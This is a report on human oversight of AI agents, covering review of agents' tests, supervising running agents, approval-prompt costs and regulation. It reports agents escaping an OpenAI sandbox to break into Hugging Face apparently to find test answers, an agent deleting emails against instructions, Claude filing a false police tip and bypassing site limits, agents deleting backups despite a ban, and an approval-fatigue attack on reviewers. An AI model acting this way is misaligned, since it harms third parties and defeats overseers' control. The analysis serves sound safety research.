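If the billing agent believes that refunds work like cancellations, it may write a test that expects a $50 charge and a $50 refund to leave $50, and the faulty code will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent has the same problem if it picks up the misunderstanding from the first agent's code, tests or explanations. The evidence suggests that agents' own tests often miss their mistakes. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), where an agent wrote tests and then code to satisfy them, most of the failures were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed tests it hadn't seen.

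Agents are also poor at noticing their earlier mistakes. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents that built software features in stages, with no feedback between stages. After a stage failed, the agents missed the error in about 95% of the later stages.

Tests written from the requirements alone, not the code, are more independent but not necessarily right. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests this way. Depending on the model, the tests rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs, but only 30% to 56% of the sets of tests accepted a correct program written by a person. If such a test fails, that is a good reason to look at the code, but it doesn't prove the code is wrong.

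A person could read the tests before relying on them, but wrong ones are hard to spot. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge short AI-written statements of what should be true of a function's result. They recognized 74% of the correct statements as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did. It is probably easier to work out the right answer to one awkward case by hand and compare it with the program's output.

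A separate review agent can do some of the checking and could catch many errors that human reviewers miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent's top five comments on each change identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards.

People seem to be better than AI reviewers at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Missing content accounted for 25% of people's comments but 5% of AI reviewers' comments. When three AI reviewers examined the same changes, each reproduced less than 4% of the 1,912 concerns people had raised. Instruction files are not ordinary code, and the scoring was strict, but the result is consistent with the difficulty of spotting choices an agent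 made without mentioning them. For example, a reviewer may need to know that one of the suppliers is in France to notice that nobody asked about the currency.

The original page may be the best evidence for checking an agent's work on the web. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 web tasks contained anything a person needed to verify the answer. Their system picks out those pages and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake and correct the search there. In a study with 14 people, the system reduced the time and effort needed for tasks they completed correctly. It can still overlook a page, and it can't show a page that the agent should have visited but didn't.

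The bookkeeper could do the same by opening the four unpaid invoices and comparing them with the suppliers' own statements, which the agent had no part in writing. The euro sign is easy to see when the originals are on the screen. This check takes longer than reading "four invoices unpaid" and a total, and it needs to happen before the email goes out.

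## Can a person watch a running agent and stop it in time?

To stop a running agent before it does permanent damage, a person has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious and have a working control. In three incidents from 2026, supervision failed at different steps. A user saw an agent deleting her emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. Staff at OpenAI saw early signs that agents were misbehaving in a security test and let the test continue. At Anthropic, an agent sent the police a false tip about a murder, and nobody noticed for about two months.

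### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how common automatic approval and interruption were in Claude Code:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

A turn here lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

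Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users who approve each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less reason to interrupt it. And as The Decoder points out, more than 90% of the time even experienced users don't step in. We can't tell whether they were watching at those times.

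Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people catch.

On difficult tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic's chart shows that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. When Claude stopped on its own, it usually did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

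Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

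### What developers do while the agent works

Researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did look at its reasoning or action log only skimmed.

The developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent "starts doing random things". Run time is a reasonable way to spot an agent that is stuck or confused, but not one that quickly deletes the wrong folder.

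The researchers suspect that the developers watched so little because they had divided their work into small tasks. The agent finished each one quickly, and the developer could then review the result. Reviewing afterward is sensible for code, which has no effect until somebody runs it, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends emails, because the review would come after the email had gone out.

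Interrupting didn't always help, either. One developer said that an agent corrected mid-task "doesn't get back on track", so the developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The agent's reasoning also didn't reliably show what had gone wrong. Another developer estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time, and was as confident then as usual.

These accounts conflict with Anthropic's figures less than they seem to, because a developer who glances at the screen, sees the agent using the wrong library and presses a key to correct it counts as interrupting without having watched the run. The two groups also differ, since the 17 developers were using agents from mid-2025 and 12 of them worked at Microsoft.

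### Why attention and skill fade

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial equipment. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it more reliably than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies which found that even motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. She also pointed out that operators who seldom do the job by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

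If the bookkeeper's agent makes a serious mistake in one out of 200 runs and does two runs each working day, the bookkeeper would watch for nearly five months, on average, between mistakes. The bookkeeper would also match few invoices by hand in that time, and might forget which supplier charges the same amount twice a month.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence comes mostly from research on other kinds of automation and other uses of AI. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is very different from supervising an agent.

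Researchers studying whether people lose skill by supervising agents rely largely on developers' own reports. For example, one developer in the Microsoft interviews spent a long time working out how the code the agent had written worked, just to make a change as small as a font size. That shows unfamiliarity with one program more than a loss of skill. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of supervising agents.

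There is somewhat better evidence that attention declines. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 prompts, although this is evidence about habituation to prompts rather than watching an agent live.

### Remedies, tested and untested

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies. The evidence for them varies a lot:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Make the reviewer name an assumption before approving | Reduced overreliance on flawed AI plans in the experiment with 214 people |
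| Plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches | Anthropic measured attention this way, but didn't test whether it improves attention |
| Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts | Inferred from research on fatigue and automation |
| Regular practice without the agent | Inferred from research on how people lose skills |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal that nobody has tested |

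Planted errors look the most promising for live watching. The problem arises because failures are rare, and they are no longer rare if the watcher sees a fake one every day. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. The fake has to be harmless, as it was in Anthropic's test.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring people this way has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the scores to judge staff performance. People who know about the scores may also learn to spot the fakes instead of real problems.

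A week has 168 hours, so watching one agent day and night takes more than four full-time people, even without allowing for breaks. For most agents, that would cost far more than the work is worth.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Research on remotely operated robots offers a simple estimate:

Number of agents = (time an agent can work unattended ÷ time it then needs from a person) + 1

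If each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can supervise five agents, attending to the other four while the first one works.

The estimate works only if the agents take turns. Five agents at three minutes each fill the whole 15-minute cycle. If all five ask at once, for example because a website they all use has gone down, the last one waits 12 minutes and the average wait is six.

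Even without a shared cause, requests overlap by chance. A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. It assumes that the 12 minutes and the three minutes are averages, that the actual times vary randomly, and that an agent stops while it waits:

| Agents | Requests that find the person busy | Average wait | Equivalent number of agents that never wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 1.4 minutes | 2.7 |
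| 5 | 69% | 3.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.8 minutes | 4.8 |

Five agents therefore do the work of four. Three more add less than one agent's worth of work and make every request wait much longer. The formula's answer of five is the most agents' worth of work the person can get, however many agents are running.

Time spent switching between agents lowers the limit. If it takes a minute to remember what each agent was doing, the attention time rises from three minutes to four, and the formula gives four agents instead of five.

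The formula also assumes that an agent asks for attention when it needs it. An agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing doesn't ask, so the person has to check. Someone who checks five agents in turn, for three minutes each, leaves each one unwatched for 12 of every 15 minutes. A mistake at a random moment would go unseen for almost five minutes on average, even if the person always spotted it immediately on looking. An agent that takes a step every five seconds would take nearly 60 more steps in that time.

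### The inbox that kept emptying

According to TechBriefly (2026), Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but when Yue connected it to her main inbox in February 2026, it deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue noticed while the agent was deleting her emails and tried repeatedly to stop it remotely. Those attempts failed, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

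The only checkpoint before the deletions was the sentence in her request, and nothing enforced it. A typed order to stop has the same weakness, because it works only if the scaffold delivers the message and the model obeys it. Shutting down the scaffold does not depend on the message being delivered or obeyed.

The weeks of good behaviour had tested whether the agent would follow instructions on a small inbox, but not whether Yue could stop it if it didn't. Anyone can check their ability to stop an agent in advance by giving it a long, harmless task and trying to interrupt it from a phone.

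### Three weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in an isolated environment, with some of its usual safeguards deliberately turned off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier occasions when its staff learned that something was wrong:

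| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert showed agents scanning the research network | Traced it to the test, and advised that there was no need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of an internal service, which agents had taken over | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs, then resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
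| July 19–20 | An alert showed unusual account activity | Stopped the test and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |

The agents reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about the credentials, Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

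On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, the monitoring alert reached people who could have stopped the test. They probably found the alert easy to explain, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. OpenAI says the incident managers did not understand in early July how much the agents were communicating with one another. It now accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

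Stopping the agents on June 27 might not have been enough by itself. OpenAI halted them after the July 5 alert and fixed the problems it had found, but they escaped by another route a day after testing resumed. Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI had shut down all known work by that family of models by July 23, then found another version running and shut it down on July 29.

Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, that it detected the break-in itself earlier that week, through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. By then, the agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had delayed its response.

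A person could hardly have kept up by reading the agents' actions. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). At 20 seconds each, reading them all would take 98 hours, about as long as the attack lasted. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct events from the log within hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers and blocked the material, so it ran an open model on its own computers.

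OpenAI later ran Auto-review, the automatic reviewer it uses in Codex, on some of the recorded runs. Auto-review had not been part of the test, but it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This check covered only a known incident, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised in other hacking tests.

### A false tip that nobody saw

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where the agent filled in a form and suggested that it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

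Anthropic's Claude agent submitted a false homicide tip through a Philadelphia police web form without needing anyone's approval, so the first person at Anthropic who could have noticed was someone reviewing its actions afterwards. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

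Watching the agent live was not a realistic safeguard here, because a person would have had to follow it across random websites in case one of its invented tasks was harmful. A rule in the scaffold against submitting forms would probably have prevented the tip. It might also have prevented another incident Anderson describes, in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it was supposed to stop before submitting them.

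*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders more reliably than having a person watch the agent, but tests on copies of websites may be less realistic.

### What makes a late stop useful

A stop is in time if the action takes longer to become permanent than the person takes to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. Faster alerts and better stop buttons shorten the person's side of this comparison. It is often easier to lengthen the other side:

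| Measure | What a person can still do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Read a message before sending it | The agent has another way to send |
| Delayed sending | Cancel the message during the delay | The delay ends before anyone looks |
| Backups | Restore deleted or altered files | The agent can delete the backups too |
| Undo | Reverse a single change | Somebody has already acted on the change |
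| Revocable credentials | Cut off the agent's access | The agent has copied the data or has other credentials |

The delay before an agent's email is sent has to match how often somebody checks the agent. Gmail lets people cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, which is useful if they quickly notice a typing error. It would rarely help someone who checks each of five agents every 15 minutes. Each agent goes unwatched for up to 12 minutes, so that person would need a delay of at least 12 minutes, plus a little time to react. Few emails from an invoice agent are so urgent that a 15-minute delay would matter.

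Backups need to be stored where the agent can't access them, since agents in one of the experiments described earlier deleted backups despite an explicit ban. Backups also don't include changes made after the last copy. If the firm backs up its files each night and the agent deletes a folder at four in the afternoon, the bookkeeper loses a day's work.

Revocable credentials help when an agent won't stop. If the agent has its own access to a mailbox, the owner may be able to withdraw that access through the mail provider from any device, including a phone. The agent can keep requesting deletions, but the provider will refuse them. This works best when each agent has its own credentials, because revoking a shared password also locks out everyone else who uses it.

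Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause its own problems. If somebody stops the bookkeeper's agent after it has deleted the old version of a spreadsheet but before it has saved the new one, the firm has neither. An agent that saves the new version before deleting the old one is safer to interrupt.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Holding those calls for a person to review would therefore interrupt little of the work. But the model that classified the calls was given one at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

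None of the five measures can reverse certain actions once they have taken effect. Hugging Face could revoke its credentials and rebuild its machines, but the agents had already downloaded four of its private code repositories. A bank may be unable to recover a payment after the recipient has withdrawn the money. If a Philadelphia detective had phoned a victim's family about the false tip, nobody could have undone the call.

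## When is a person's approval worth its cost, and should rules require it?

Approval is worth asking for when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of asking. Suppose a reviewer earns $90 an hour and an agent does something harmful once in a thousand actions. An ordinary 20-second prompt then pays for itself only if a harmful action costs more than about $3,700 on average. But a company making this calculation may count only its own losses, which is one reason to consider rules requiring approval.

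### The break-even loss

A scaffold should ask a person about an action if

p × r × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × g

The symbols mean:

- p: the chance that the action is harmful.
- r: the catch rate, or the chance that the person stops a harmful action.
- L: the average loss from a harmful action that goes ahead.
- c: the cost of the reviewer's time.
- w: the cost of the agent's wait.
- f: the false-stop rate, or the chance that the person refuses an acceptable action.
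- g: the cost of refusing an acceptable action.

The left side is the average loss that one prompt prevents, and the right side is the prompt's cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that offer help unasked, with separate terms for interruption, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy.

At $90 an hour, 20 seconds of a reviewer's time costs $0.50. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and one action in a thousand is harmful, the break-even loss per harmful action is $0.50 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136), or about $3,700. With the ledger that Hossain and colleagues designed, reviewers took 33 seconds ($0.83) and stopped 76% of harmful requests, which lowers the break-even loss to about $1,100 at the same harm rate.

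Those figures leave out waiting and mistaken refusals. Suppose each mistaken refusal takes three minutes of the reviewer's time to sort out ($4.50), and each wait costs the firm $1 in delayed work:

| Costs included | Break-even loss, 20-second prompt | Break-even loss, 33-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | $3,700 | $1,100 |
| Also mistaken refusals | $4,700 | $1,900 |
| Also the agent's wait | $12,000 | $3,200 |

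The second row uses false-stop rates of 3% for the short prompt, taken from Claude Code users in general, and 14.2% for the ledger. The wage, the 20 seconds, the harm rate and the costs of waiting and refusals are assumptions.

The two catch rates also come from very different studies, and the ledger's rate would probably be lower in real workplaces, where far fewer requests are harmful. But if we count only the reviewer's time, the longer review is still better value if it catches more than about 22% of harmful actions.

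The break-even loss falls as the action becomes more likely to be wrong. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, the break-even loss is about $370 for the short prompt and $110 for the longer review, again counting only the reviewer's time. An engineer at Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed makes a similar calculation informally, weighing the time saved against the mistakes Claude could plausibly make and how catastrophic they would be.

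A prompt is worth much less if a permission classifier has already checked the action. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. If a person reviewed everything the classifier let through, at $0.50 a prompt, the break-even loss would be roughly $88,000. With only six cases, the true figure could be from about $40,000 to $240,000. The break-even loss would be lower where the reviewer knows something the classifier can't, for example that the October folder is the only copy.

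### When nobody is there to answer

The wait can cost more than the review, so an agent that needs information may do better to look for it first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask a person who is not always available. While it waits for a reply, another search is worthwhile if its cost is less than

q × (η + w/a)

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η (eta) is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of waiting for one period, and a is the chance that the person is available in any period. The average wait is therefore 1/a periods.

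Suppose an answer costs $0.50, each minute of waiting costs $0.10, and the bookkeeper has a one-in-ten chance of being free in any minute. Getting an answer then costs $1.50 on average, including the wait. A search that costs $0.20 is worthwhile if it has more than about a 13% chance of finding the finance director's address. After each failed search, the agent should lower its estimate of the next one's chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, it stops searching after five failures.

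An agent can find a missing fact by searching, but it can't get permission that way. If the bookkeeper has forbidden it to send emails without approval, it has to wait for that approval no matter how many addresses it finds.

### What one prompt costs the next

The break-even formula treats each prompt separately, so it omits any effect one prompt has on how well the person reviews later ones. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. If the prompts caused that drop, each one makes the person less likely to catch a dangerous command later.

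Suppose the catch rate falls steadily, by 0.24 percentage points per prompt, and a harmful action costs $10,000. In a session with 41 prompts, the first one costs $0.50 of the reviewer's time. It also lowers the catch rate for the 40 prompts after it, which adds 40 × 0.001 × 0.0024 × $10,000, or $0.96, in expected harm, for a total cost of $1.46. If its action has the usual one-in-a-thousand risk, the prompt prevents $1.70 of harm on average, so it is barely worthwhile. If the action is routine, with a tenth of that risk, the prompt prevents $0.17 of harm at the same cost.

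Removing routine prompts can therefore stop more harm than adding prompts. If a person sees 100 prompts, and the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 and then stays there, the average catch rate is 8%. If the scaffold prompts for only the ten riskiest actions, the average is nearly 16%. If those ten include 80% of the harmful actions, the person would stop about 13% of all harmful actions instead of 8%. Using only ten prompts stops more harm as long as they cover just over half of the harmful actions.

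This depends on the prompts having caused the drop, which the experiment doesn't establish.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* reaches a similar result in a simulation with 125 actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of prompts exceeds its capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each extra prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was asked about every action, compared with 42% when it was asked about 64% of all actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, and about two thirds of the actions were dangerous, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

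The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by placing one malicious action after many harmless ones. When the scaffold requested approval for 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it requested approval for 26%, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

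Even the first term in the formula, the chance of harm, is partly a matter of opinion. In the simulation, a model judged the 125 actions as three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Two firms could therefore use the same formula with the same agent and ask a person to approve very different numbers of actions.

### Do people get more done with fewer prompts?

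Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers submit about 25% more pull requests, which are code changes proposed for others to review. Claude also works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck, but this is mostly to be expected because Anthropic designed auto mode to remove prompts.

The 25% doesn't establish that auto mode makes people more productive, because users chose whether to turn it on. Someone with a lot of code to write has more reason to turn off the prompts and would probably submit more changes in any mode. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after they switched.

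Counting pull requests has its own problems, because some are tiny, some get rejected, and some contain errors that take days to fix. Each also needs a review. If that takes half an hour, a developer who goes from eight pull requests a week to ten adds an hour of reviewing a week, enough time to answer 180 approval prompts at 20 seconds each.

Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as people granting more autonomy and getting better results, but its models also improved during those months, and a better model would succeed more often and need less correction.

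Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a much larger figure for the company's own staff. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code, and engineers directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

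None of these figures measures the hours people spend supervising. An engineer who used to spend half an hour a day reading 500 lines before merging them would need four hours to read 4,000 lines as carefully. If review time hasn't grown that much, people must be reading faster, reading less or leaving some of the review to other agents. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that engineers were moving towards managing AI systems. This suggests that supervision has become a larger part of the job, but doesn't show how much larger.

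METR (2026) tried to estimate human time directly, using a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It compared the time they spent with a model's estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need without AI. The estimated time savings are probably too high, because people usually do work they specialise in and would have been faster without AI than the model assumed. The method also infers people's time from the messages they typed, so it could easily miss time spent reading code.

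A better experiment would randomly assign people to approval modes and count every hour they spend on a task, including review and repairs, until somebody accepts the result. A firm could run this experiment with its own staff. Fewer prompts would still be an improvement if people finished the same amount of work with less tedium, as a manager at Garner Health says they do.

### What the EU AI Act requires

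Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it doesn't apply to any of them yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Those for sensitive uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in certain regulated products, or that are such products | 2 August 2028 |

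The sensitive uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems already on the market when the requirements start are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. An agent that matches invoices probably isn't, while one that screens job applicants probably is. Adding human approval doesn't take an agent out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines. Under the draft, regulators would also assess a system of several agents as a whole. The guidelines date from May 2026 and aren't strictly binding, though they will influence regulators, according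 to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
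- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt from this rule.

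If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of errors independently, adding the second doubles the cost but raises the share caught to only about 25%. The share will be lower if they tend to miss the same errors.

The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide. But the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since most people who click through prompts all day probably already know that they should read them.

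### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's guidance deals with approval prompts much more directly. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It recommends requiring approval at important points:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
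- irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and sending messages
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task
- anything else the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The framework also recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests a written justification for high-risk decisions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the scaffold should block it by default.

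One of the framework's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It reads files without asking for approval, and approval to edit files lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects.

IMDA suggests checking that people are still paying attention by tracking how often they refuse or change an action and how long they take. A low refusal rate or a short response time may be a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

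The scaffold can record these measures automatically, but like approval rates, they don't show whether reviewers catch harmful actions. A reviewer who knows that the employer is tracking refusals can also manipulate the measures by refusing a few harmless requests and waiting ten seconds before approving the rest.

### Friction or accountability?

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its evidence is that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. It would rather have rules focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Several other companies share the concern about constant prompts. Perplexity has named approval fatigue as a central weakness, and Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, make the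 same point for the coding tool Cursor.

All three companies sell agents and would benefit from fewer interruptions, but the experiments mostly support their position on routine prompts. A rule requiring approval for every action would also use up attention that people need for the few dangerous ones.

But experienced users' preferences are a poor guide to protecting everyone else. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from software development, where people can test the work before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift away from approval may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

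The person who delegates a task may not be the one who suffers if it goes wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. That passenger never saw an approval prompt and may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo argue that affected people need to learn what happened and which organisation is responsible, and need a way to challenge the action and get it corrected.

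They looked for such arrangements in 63 public research papers, technical documents and policy frameworks about agents. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, checkpoint placement in six, ways to recover from a bad action in two, and a way to challenge a bad action in one. Companies may have procedures they don't publish, so these counts don't measure how often affected people have no recourse.

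The break-even formula shows why a company might provide too little review without being careless. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects one job applicant in a thousand, and each error costs the employer $200 and the applicant $10,000. Reviewing a decision takes 33 seconds, costs $0.83 and catches 76% of errors. Each review saves the employer only $0.15 on average, so the employer has no financial reason to pay for it. The average saving is $7.75 when the applicant's loss is included, so the review is clearly worthwhile overall, and a rule could make the employer do it.

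Money may also be the wrong measure for some decisions. An applicant might reasonably want a person to be answerable for a rejection even if an automatic check makes fewer mistakes. That person must understand the case and have the power to refuse the agent's proposal. An employee who must approve 500 rejections in a morning has no time to consider them and so can't use that power in practice, but may still be blamed for the decisions.

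The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that constant approval requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. They would put checkpoints where an action is consequential or hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where someone other than the user is affected. Anthropic also recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The remaining dispute is whether the law should decide where those checkpoints go or leave that to companies whose customers don't bear all of the harm.

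### Requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors

A rule could require a company that relies on human approval to show that its reviewers catch planted errors. A company whose reviewers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would satisfy a rule that required only approval, but a rule that required evidence would make it ask for approval less often, improve its requests or add an automatic check.

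This could also make Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system more concrete. The article contains no minimum catch rate, and how to check compliance is still an open question, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines.

The test would take little of the reviewers' time. Judging 100 planted errors at 33 seconds each takes 55 minutes, or about $83 at $90 an hour. But a small number of errors gives an imprecise result. If a reviewer catches five out of ten, the true catch rate could be between about 19% and 81%. With 50 out of 100, the range is about 40% to 60%. At one planted error per reviewer each working day, a single reviewer would need about five months to reach 100. A team of ten would need two weeks, but their combined result might not reveal one person who approves everything.

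Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the company plants ten more in every thousand, bad requests become 11 times as common, and people have more reason to look for them. This improves safety while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate wouldn't apply after it stopped.

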